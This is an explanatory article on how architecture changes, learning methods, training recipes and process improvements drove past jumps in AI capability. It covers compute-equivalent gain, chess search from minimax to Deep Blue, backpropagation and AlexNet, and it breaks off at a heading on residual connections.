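# Architecture changes and process improvements as sources of past jumps in AI capability

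## Kinds of change and how their gains are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable since the 1950s through two broad kinds of change. The first is change to a system's internal structure and the way it learns. The second is change in how people use a system that has finished learning, such as letting a chess program look more moves ahead, or asking a language model the same question a hundred times and keeping the best answer. Both kinds arrived while computers were getting faster and collections of data were growing, and new designs have often reached the public in programs that also ran on more machines than their predecessors. Dividing the credit among these causes therefore requires carefully defined terms and a unit of measurement.

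### Networks, training and inference

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units that work in parallel. Each connection has a number called its weight, and O'Reilly's *Foundations of Neural Networks and Deep Learning* explains that the weights are the network's main long-term store of information. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. In most networks, the units form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before.

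Training sets the weights. It requires examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and its usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The total loss, in the notation of Fleuret, in *Back-propagation*, is the sum of the losses on the individual examples. Training computes the slope of this total with respect to every weight w and moves each weight a small step downhill:

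w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This rule is gradient descent, and backpropagation computes the slopes in a network of many layers. During inference, after training, the weights stay fixed and the network turns new inputs into outputs.

Training and inference both use arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses a common approximation for training compute, C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. Under this approximation, 6 × 10²¹ FLOP can train a model with one billion weights on a trillion tokens, or one with ten billion weights on a hundred billion tokens. Which of these models is better is an empirical question.

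### Five sources of improvement

A new system may outperform an old one because of its architecture. A network's architecture is its structure before any training, meaning which computations it performs and how its parts connect. *Architecture Design*, a textbook section, names depth and width as the main choices for a simple chain of layers. Replacing a network that reads a sentence word by word with one that compares all the words at once is a much larger architectural change than adjusting depth or width.

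The learning method is the procedure that sets a network's weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented backpropagation as "a new learning procedure". Unlike with earlier, simpler procedures, the hidden units, which are neither input nor output, came to represent useful features of the task. A network gains little from hidden units if nobody knows how to set their weights.

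A training recipe covers the remaining choices in a training run. These include the optimizer (the exact rule that turns slopes into steps), the schedule for lowering the learning rate, any regularization that discourages the network from memorizing its examples, and the split of compute between model size and data. The two ways of using 6 × 10²¹ FLOP described above differ only in that split.

A laboratory can also keep the structure, method and recipe the same and use more compute, gather more text, or clean the text it has. When someone credits an advance to a new idea, scale and data are always another possible explanation. Separating these effects takes deliberate work. For example, Patel and Han took one model recipe and one body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained every recipe on every body of text.

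Process improvements leave the weights fixed and change how people use the trained system, through search, repeated sampling or longer deliberation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed a wider category that they call post-training enhancements. Some of these are process improvements, such as showing the model a few solved problems, asking it to reason step by step, or running a program that passes subtasks between copies of it. Others involve fine-tuning, a short further round of training that alters the weights.

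Real innovations can fall into more than one of these categories. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which is a change in process, but its developers trained it to do so. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, began to work for language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to earn some reward. He counts that as in large part an advance in data.

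*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, divides the same history differently, into five categories: the core learning algorithm, techniques that make long inputs practical, hardware-specific optimization, data, and changes that "efficiency" does not capture, such as training on human preferences. This scheme is suitable for adding up efficiency gains, but it is too coarse for determining whether network structure in particular mattered, because it puts architecture and optimizers in one category.

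### Two senses of "architectural"

Backpropagation, attention and scaling laws are different kinds of advance, though they are often listed together as architectural breakthroughs. Backpropagation is a learning method. Attention, an operation by which a network weighs the tokens of its input against one another, is an architecture. Scaling laws are an empirical finding that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grow. Researchers use them to choose recipes.

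Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, had to separate architecture from training process to measure the effects of each. Their comparison includes a "Kaplan Transformer", named after a 2020 paper on scaling laws. They stress that this is an ordinary network of its period trained under a particular policy for allocating compute, not a separate architecture. Under that policy, the number of weights grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. The later "Chinchilla" policy raises both at about the same rate. A model's architecture alone is not enough to determine which policy was used.

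In the narrow sense, "architectural" refers only to network structure. In the broad sense, it covers any change to the architecture, learning method or training recipe. Attention is architectural in both senses, while backpropagation and recipes based on scaling laws are architectural only in the broad sense. A claim that architecture produced an advance needs to specify which sense is meant, because it can be true in one sense and false in the other.

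Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually cover even more. Gundlach and colleagues define an algorithm as everything about training except compute. Anson Ho, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, uses the term "software progress" instead and includes better data in it. He has used the older term himself but thinks it is probably a misnomer. Because these definitions are so broad, a large estimate of such progress is not by itself evidence about architecture in either sense.

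### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores make a poor common currency, because five points on one benchmark may represent more than fifteen on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed to convert improvements into training compute instead, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and the innovation.
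3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the innovation would need to match it.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Both models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no run using less compute would have reached the same performance. Otherwise the ratio reflects both the gain from the innovation and the compute wasted by a poor training recipe.

Gundlach and colleagues treat this ratio as a function of compute. If method A needs compute C to reach a given performance and method A′ needs C/f(C), then the gain of A′ over A is f(C). In the simplest case, f is constant. If f = 3, A′ needs 10²⁰ FLOP to match what A achieves with 3 × 10²⁰, and the ratio is the same for budgets ten thousand times larger. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the curve for A′ is the curve for A shifted left by a constant distance.

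A gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C. Suppose that each method's loss, minus a floor E that reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, follows a power law:

L_A − E = a · C^(−α)  and  L_A′ − E = b · C^(−β), with β greater than α

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that A′ needs gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 to an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads in sequence, and 0.093 to a modern Transformer, the attention-based design that replaced it. With these values for α and β, the gain grows as about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the table, the gain starts at 10, a round number chosen for illustration, for a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and its growth is shown next to a constant gain of 3.

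| Compute spent with A (FLOP) | A′ needs, if the gain is always 3 | Growing gain | A′ needs, with the growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 69 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 480 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Neither method changed between the top and bottom rows. The fitted exponents come from networks with under 30 million weights, so the bottom row also depends on the two power laws holding far beyond the range tested.

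When the gain from A′ varies with scale, its size depends on the compute budget at which it is measured. Davidson's ratio fixes the budget of the new method, while f(C) uses the budget of the old one. If the gain grows with scale, it matters which budget is meant, since the 480 in the table corresponds to 10²² FLOP with A, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with A′. A worse confusion concerns when the progress happened. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which a Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Measuring against the LSTM would then show a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the Transformer.

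Small experiments can also make a change look worse than it would at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) observes that a test at any one scale can reveal a constant gain, but a scale-dependent gain requires tests at many scales. A scale-dependent gain can even start below 1, meaning that the change hurts performance at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with several methods they had classified as compute-dependent. These methods hurt performance at the smaller size and roughly matched the baseline at the larger one, so a researcher who tested only the smaller size would have dropped them.

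Experimenters calculate the gain from their curves in slightly different ways. Patel and Han take a performance level that the reference model reached, find the smallest budget at which the candidate reaches it, and divide the reference model's budget by the candidate's. In their ablations, which swap out one component at a time, Gundlach and colleagues set the performance level at the lowest loss that every version reached. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could often give only a lower bound. For example, if a small model with web search beats a plain model that used twenty times the compute, the gain on that benchmark is more than 20.

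A gain measured on one benchmark may not carry over to another. A calculator helps with arithmetic and does little for translation, whereas more training compute tends to help with both. Gains also don't simply multiply, because a component worth a factor of two by itself may be worth less when combined with another. Gundlach and colleagues measured combined gains well below the product of the separate ones. Gains are expressed in training compute, so they leave out any extra compute used at inference. Davidson and colleagues list that increase separately, and it ranges from nothing to a hundredfold or more. For a process improvement, most of the added compute is often at inference.

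Patel and Han suspect that recent model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the machines' memory. A ratio between two budgets measures this benefit poorly, because the old method may have no working run at the larger budget to compare with.

### Three meanings of "jump"

People call an advance a jump for different reasons. The new system may score much higher than the previous one. Its score may be above the existing trend, even if the gain is small. Or it may do something no earlier system could do.

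Suppose a laboratory tests its systems on an exam of 100 questions. Its first three, built with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP of training compute, score 20, 30 and 40, a trend of ten points for each tenfold increase. Here are three possible successors:

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Score on trend | Correct answers to a kind of question no earlier system ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
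| P | 10²⁵ | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Q | 10²² | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| R | 10²² | 40 | 40 | 3 |

P's 30-point rise would make headlines, but it came entirely from a thousandfold increase in compute and is in line with the trend. Q scores only 8 points higher than the last system, but the old method would have needed about 6.3 times the compute to gain those points, so Q's compute-equivalent gain is 6.3. R has the same total score as the last system. It solves three geometry proofs that every earlier system failed to solve, but misses three easier questions elsewhere that the last system got right, so the change doesn't show up in the score or the trend.

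The second meaning depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If the earlier systems had appeared a year apart and P came a year after the last of them, P might well depart from the trend too when plotted against release date instead of compute.

The third meaning is the hardest to establish. An earlier system that failed a question once might have solved it on the thousandth attempt, or with a better prompt. Marking schemes can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If a problem has ten independent steps and earns credit only when all are right, a system that gets 60% of steps right solves it 0.6% of the time, and one that gets 93% right solves it 48% of the time.

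Compute-equivalent gain cannot measure a true case of the third kind. If method A levels off below the performance that A′ reaches, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and f(C) has no value there, as Gundlach and colleagues note. With a finite budget, though, an experimenter may be unable to tell whether a method has levelled off or is still improving very slowly.

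## Chess search and backpropagation, 1950 to 2011

Chess programs were among the most visible successes of AI in the second half of the twentieth century, and nearly all of them worked by search. Programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand, with no network to train, and a program's strength depended largely on how many positions it could judge before it had to move. Computer chess therefore provides some early measurements of how much extra inference compute improves performance. Over the same decades, other researchers sought a way to train networks with hidden units. By 1986 they had a working method, backpropagation, but for about 25 years it succeeded only in scattered applications.

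### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Most early chess programs followed a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon, according to *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991). A program of this kind treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and one move by one side is a ply. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so no program can search the whole tree. The program stops at a chosen depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a number. The number depends mostly on a count of each side's pieces, with smaller terms for factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

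Minimax turns these numbers into a choice of move. It assumes that the program will take the branch with the highest number and that the opponent will take the one with the lowest. Suppose that a program looks two plies ahead, and that it has three possible moves with three replies to each:

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
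| A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Move B could lead to a score of 9, but the opponent would choose the reply that leaves only 2. The program plays C, which guarantees 4. Minimax evaluates all nine final positions to choose this move.

Alpha-beta pruning chooses the same move but evaluates fewer positions. Examining A shows that the program can get at least 3. The first reply to B is worth 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the program rejects it without evaluating the other replies. It evaluates seven positions in all. This number depends heavily on the order in which positions are examined. A program that started with C, and then happened to look first at the opponent's best replies to A and B, would evaluate only five.

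Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the limit the opponent can already enforce. A cutoff against beta needs a third ply. In Marsland's example, the opponent has one reply that holds the program to 5. After a different reply, the program's first continuation is worth 6. A sensible opponent will avoid that second reply, so the search can skip the program's remaining continuations after it.

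With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, minimax evaluates W^D positions. If alpha-beta always examines the best move first, it evaluates

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For the small tree above, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at two plies it gives 69 positions instead of 1,225, a saving of about 18 times. At eight plies it gives 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion, a saving of about 750,000 times. Alpha-beta is thus a scale-dependent gain, though in inference compute and not in training compute. These figures are the best case, since a program that always knew the best move would have no need to search.

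Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described pruning in 1958, though Marsland notes that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore later traced the idea to John McCarthy's group at MIT. Many later refinements improved the order in which programs searched moves or avoided repeated work. Mac Hack Six, an MIT program of 1967, kept a table of positions it had already evaluated, because different sequences of moves often reach the same position. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists several more refinements, including iterative deepening and search extensions. In iterative deepening, the program searches one ply, then two, then three, and uses each search to order the moves for the next. Search extensions follow certain lines beyond the normal depth.

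### Playing strength and search depth

Programmers disagreed about whether to focus on search depth or chess knowledge. Some wrote selective programs, which discarded implausible moves early, roughly as human players do. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories preferred to search every move, and in 1977 they developed Belle, a custom machine for doing so. By 1980 its circuits could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine* reports that Belle looked four plies ahead at first and eight by its championship debut in 1978, and that in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master.

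Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, at the 1980 world computer championship and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. But the two programs differed in many ways besides depth. Thompson ran a cleaner comparison by playing Belle against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper.

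Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is d points ahead should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half, so a 200-point lead corresponds to about 76%. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports that Belle gained an average of 246 points per ply in Thompson's first experiment, at depths of 3 to 8, and 217 per ply in the second, at depths of 4 to 9. With good move ordering, each further ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or roughly 6, so a gain of 246 points per ply is a little under 100 points per doubling of compute. Thompson roughly extrapolated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

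However, each pairing played only 20 games. Belle searching five plies scored 14.5 out of 20 against Belle searching four. By the formula Heinz uses, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 53% to 92%, or a lead of about 20 to 430 Elo points. Results from so few games can show that an extra ply helps, but not whether the sixth ply helps as much as the fourth.

Other groups repeated the experiment with their own programs and found gains of about 195 to 232 rating points per ply. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that the deeper-searching program usually scored roughly 80% of the points. They contrasted this with Othello and checkers, where each additional ply helped less. Heinz reanalyzed the earlier chess experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences in strength with confidence.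 He estimated that a test for diminishing returns would need at least 1,000 games per match.

He then ran one, with the commercial program Fritz 6 and 14,650 games between versions that differed by one ply:

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper version's wins | Draws | Deeper version's score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 72.5% | 169 |
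| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 84 |

From seven plies onwards, each further ply helped less than the one before. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8, but he could not determine exactly how fast they fell. As search depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more, while its loss rate stayed about the same. This is plausibly because the shallower version made fewer game-losing mistakes for the deeper one to exploit.

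The experiment tested only one program, and Fritz ran with its usual extensions and pruning, so "12 plies" was a nominal depth and some lines ran longer or shorter. Rating gaps between near-identical programs may also differ from those measured against other opponents. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than the earlier matches. It shows a process improvement in which each added ply gained less strength while the computation needed for each ply kept multiplying.

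### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. People usually remember its hardware, which had 480 custom chess chips in a 30-node supercomputer and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer estimates that Kasparov examined two positions a second.

Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle had been in 1980. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if a Belle-class machine ran a thousand times faster. A factor of 1,250 is a little over ten doublings. At 100 Elo points per doubling, a master-level machine rated 2,200 would reach about 3,200, some 400 points above Kasparov. A player with that lead should score about 5.5 points in six games, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. Six games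 are too few to prove much, but the shortfall is in the direction that Heinz's later measurements would suggest.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists five factors behind the machine's win: the single-chip search engine, parallelism at several levels, a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function, and effective use of a database of grandmaster games. By the time the team designed the Deep Blue chip, they treated its raw speed as secondary. They tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players.

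The effects of hardware and hand-written knowledge are hard to separate because Deep Blue's chip evaluated positions itself. A more elaborate evaluation formula slows an ordinary program, so it searches less deeply, but building the formula into circuits reduced that slowdown. The team also revised the chip substantially between Deep Blue's loss to Kasparov in 1996 and its win in 1997, so comparing the two matches does not isolate the effect of speed either. To separate the effects, the team would have needed to test a fast Deep Blue with a crude evaluation and a slow one with the full evaluation, each over hundreds of games against strong opponents.

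A later match suggests that hardware on Deep Blue's scale was not essential. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 while running on a personal computer. It examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. The opponent was different and the match was again short, but better search and evaluation had evidently made up for much of the difference in speed.

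The progress in chess did not transfer to other fields. Chess suits search unusually well, since the rules let a program simulate the result of any move exactly and counting pieces already gives a usable evaluation. A formula for king safety is of no use in reading handwriting, or even in Go, where AlphaGo later depended on learned evaluation. The strongest chess programs still used hand-written evaluation in December 2017, when Silver, Hubert and colleagues described them in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* as combining search with evaluation functions that human experts had refined over decades.

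### The limits of a single layer

Neural networks offered a way to avoid writing such formulas by hand, if someone could train them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, had one layer of adjustable weights. Its output was 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant b, was above zero, and 0 otherwise. Its learning rule raised the weights on the active inputs if the output was 0 and should have been 1, and lowered them if the output was 1 and should have been 0.

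Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed what such machines could and could not compute in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The standard small example of a failure is exclusive or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for inputs 0 and 0: b ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
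- for inputs 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, so more training or data can't help. This is a limit of the architecture in the narrow sense, and one of the few cases in the field's history where someone could prove that a task was impossible for a system, rather than merely hard.

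A hidden layer removes the limit. One hidden unit can output 1 when at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 only when both are. The output unit then needs to fire when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off, which a perceptron can do. Researchers already knew this in 1969, but they lacked a good way for the network to find such hidden units by itself. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, and training examples don't include correct outputs for hidden units. Working out which internal weights to change after a wrong answer, and by how much, is called the credit-assignment problem. Minsky and Papert said they expected the extension to several layers to be sterile, though they presented this as an intuitive judgement that others should test.

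### The chain rule, applied backwards

Backpropagation solves the problem with calculus. It replaces the perceptron's abrupt switch, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, with a smooth function, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the loss. The chain rule then gives the size of that change. The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit h, one output y and a target t:

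h = s(w₁x)

y = w₂h

L = ½(y − t)²

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and its slope at any point is h(1 − h). Let x = 2, t = 1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Running the network forwards gives h = 0.5, y = 0.5 and a loss of 0.125. The slopes follow from the output backwards:

1. For the output, ∂L/∂y = y − t = −0.5.
2. For the second weight, ∂L/∂w₂ = −0.5 × h = −0.25.
3. For the hidden unit, ∂L/∂h = −0.5 × w₂ = −0.5.
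4. For the first weight, ∂L/∂w₁ = −0.5 × h(1 − h) × x = −0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = −0.25.

With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent subtracts each slope from its weight, so w₁ becomes 0.25 and w₂ becomes 1.25. Running the network forwards again gives h ≈ 0.622, y ≈ 0.778 and a loss of about 0.025, a fifth of what it was.

Step 3 is the only step with no counterpart in Rosenblatt's rule. It gives the hidden unit its own error signal, which measures how the loss would change if the unit's output changed. In a larger network, a hidden unit feeds many others, and its error signal is the sum of those units' signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight and by the slope of the receiving unit's function.

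Working backwards also takes far less arithmetic. Estimating the slopes by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 10,000 extra runs per step for a network with 10,000 weights. One backward pass finds all the slopes with about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. The factor of 6 in the formula C = 6ND is the sum of roughly two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

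The same arithmetic makes deep networks hard to train. The signal is multiplied by h(1 − h), which is never more than 0.25, in every layer it crosses. After ten layers, these factors shrink it to at most about a millionth of its original size, unless large weights compensate. The early layers could therefore receive a correct signal that was too weak to train them. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this vanishing gradient problem in 1991.

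### Who invented backpropagation

Credit for backpropagation has long been disputed. Engineers in control theory used related backward calculations in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and he showed how to compute the derivative of a result with respect to every earlier quantity in one backward pass. He did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the idea in a 1974 thesis at Harvard and in the early 1980s proposed using it to train neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun arrived at their own versions around 1985.

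"Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors," a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, became the standard reference for backpropagation. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer, has argued for years that it gets credit that belongs to Linnainmaa and Werbos. Hinton has said that he has received too much of the credit and that several people invented versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart did.

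Much of the disagreement over who invented backpropagation is about what counts as the invention. Linnainmaa has the strongest claim to the algorithm, and Werbos has an early claim to its use in neural networks. The 1986 paper's distinctive contribution was its experiments showing that the method could produce useful hidden units, which persuaded many researchers to try it. The advance is hard to date because the algorithm was published sixteen years before the paper that made it popular, and the mathematics barely changed in between.

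### A digit reader from 1989

A network that read handwritten zip codes for the U.S. Postal Service showed both the promise of backpropagation and its early limits. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained it on 7,291 images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the test digits.

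Much of the success came from the architecture, which was a convolutional network. Each unit in the first layer took its input from a 5-by-5-pixel patch of the image, and large groups of units shared the same 25 weights, so the network could detect the same feature anywhere in the image. The first layer had nearly 20,000 connections but only 1,068 values to learn. The abstract of *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* presents this design as a way of building constraints from the task into the network. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), reports an error rate of 1% when the system could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. In that paper, LeCun and colleagues argue that a network with fewer free values to fit is more likely to be right about examples it has not seen, provided it keeps enough computational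 power for the task.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt this network and asked how much better he could make it with 33 years of hindsight. The original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection, MNIST, to the same size and drew the same number of them. His copy had an error rate of 4.09%, close to the original. He then added modern changes one after another, keeping the layers, the number of weights and the set of training images the same:

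| Each row keeps the changes above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability given to the right digit) in place of squared error | 4.38% |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel, with longer training | 2.19% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler unit function | 1.59% |

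Together these changes cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32 on a test set of 2,007 digits. Almost all of the changes were to the training recipe. The one structural change, the simpler unit function, did little when he tried it alone on the original network. A different random start might alter the differences between neighbouring rows, since the first change added only five mistakes and the second removed fifteen. The largest improvement came from the shifted images, which make it harder for a network to memorize its examples.

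Karpathy also tested data by itself. He raised the plain reproduction's training set from 7,291 images to 50,000 and trained for longer, which cut the error from 4.09% to 2.74%. With the larger set and the modern recipe together, the error was 1.25%. The recipe alone removed about 61% of the mistakes, seven times the data removed about a third, and both together removed 69%. If the two gains had been independent, the error would have been about 1.07%. They overlap, probably because shifting images by a pixel also produces more data from the same originals.

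Karpathy thought that further gains would need a larger network, and so a faster computer, but he did not train one, so he did not measure the effect of size. He tried a tiny attention-based network with about the same number of weights and operations as the convolutional one, but could not get it to perform as well. Attention-based networks later became competitive on images, so this looks like another change that a researcher testing only at small scale would have rejected. Karpathy also left out some well-known later techniques because, in his view, they only become relevant in much larger networks.

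### Why there was no broad jump before 2012

The lack of better training recipes helps explain the long delay, since those recipes account for most of the improvement that Karpathy found in his experiment. The modern recipe needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken about twelve days in 1989 instead of three. A group that had known about dropout and shifted images could have built a much better digit reader with the machines of the time.

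Even with these improvements, the 1989 network could still only have read digits. Handwritten digits come in ten classes and fit into 256 grey pixels, and a network with fewer than 10,000 weights can classify nearly all of them correctly. Photographs of ordinary objects need far larger networks, and larger networks need far more labelled examples. In 1989 neither the examples nor the computers existed. Karpathy's laptop trained the 1989 network in 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. Without that growth in speed, researchers could not have applied the same improvements to larger networks. Vanishing gradients also made deep networks hard to train, even for researchers with enough computing power.

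Backpropagation did have successes in these years. By the late 1990s, networks based on LeCun's were reading a sizeable share of the cheques written in the United States. On many other problems, though, the available datasets were small, and methods such as support vector machines performed as well or better and were easier to train, so most researchers had little reason to prefer neural networks. That changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network also trained by backpropagation.

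The core of the learning method, backpropagation, was therefore in place for a quarter of a century before the broad gains arrived. Those gains all came from systems trained with it, so it was necessary in practice, although another learning method might also have worked. The long delay shows that it was not sufficient. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain from backpropagation in 1989, on the largest network anyone could then train, would have given little indication of how much the method would help at the scale of 2012.

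## Image recognition, 2012 to 2023

The annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, was a much harder test of image recognition than reading handwritten digits. Entrants trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and then had it label photographs it had not seen. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Top-1 error is the share for which the program's first guess was wrong.

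### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network. Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used several classifiers based on hand-designed image features. Earlier progress had been much slower. On the 2010 competition's photographs, the best top-5 error was 28.2% in the competition and 25.7% in later published work, before AlexNet cut it to 17.0%.

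The winning entry combined seven networks:

| 2012 competition | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Runner-up | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Average of five AlexNets | 16.4% |
| The same five, plus two that first trained on 15 million images | 15.3% |

A single network therefore accounts for 8.0 points of the 10.9-point lead. Its score benefits from a small process improvement, averaging predictions over ten patches of each photograph. Without this averaging, AlexNet's top-5 error on the 2010 photographs was 18.3% instead of 17.0%.

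Convolutional layers and backpropagation dated from the 1980s, but nobody had used them to train a network as large as AlexNet on ImageNet. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the zip-code network of 1989, and it was trained on about 165 times as many images. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), consumer chips that perform many multiplications at once.

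AlexNet also used a simpler unit function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). Its slope is 1 whenever z is positive, so an error signal passes through an active unit without shrinking. A small test network reached a given training error about six times as fast with ReLUs as with an older S-shaped function. Dropout reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of training steps. Without it, the network overfitted substantially, since it had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million photographs to train on.

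Krizhevsky and his colleagues measured the effects of some of the other components separately. Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about 2 points. Halving the number of filters in most convolutional layers, so that the network fitted on one GPU, raised it by 1.7 points. Random changes to the colour and brightness of the training images lowered it by a little over 1 point. These effects are small compared with AlexNet's 8.2-point lead in top-1 error over the best earlier published result on the 2010 photographs.

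None of these tests isolated the effect of the large training set. The nearest comparison is a single network that first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. Its top-5 error was 16.6% instead of 18.2%, but it also had an extra layer. There is no single correct way to divide AlexNet's lead among the ingredients, because they depended on one another. A network of this size needed GPUs to finish training in days and a large collection of photographs to avoid memorizing them.

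### Residual connections

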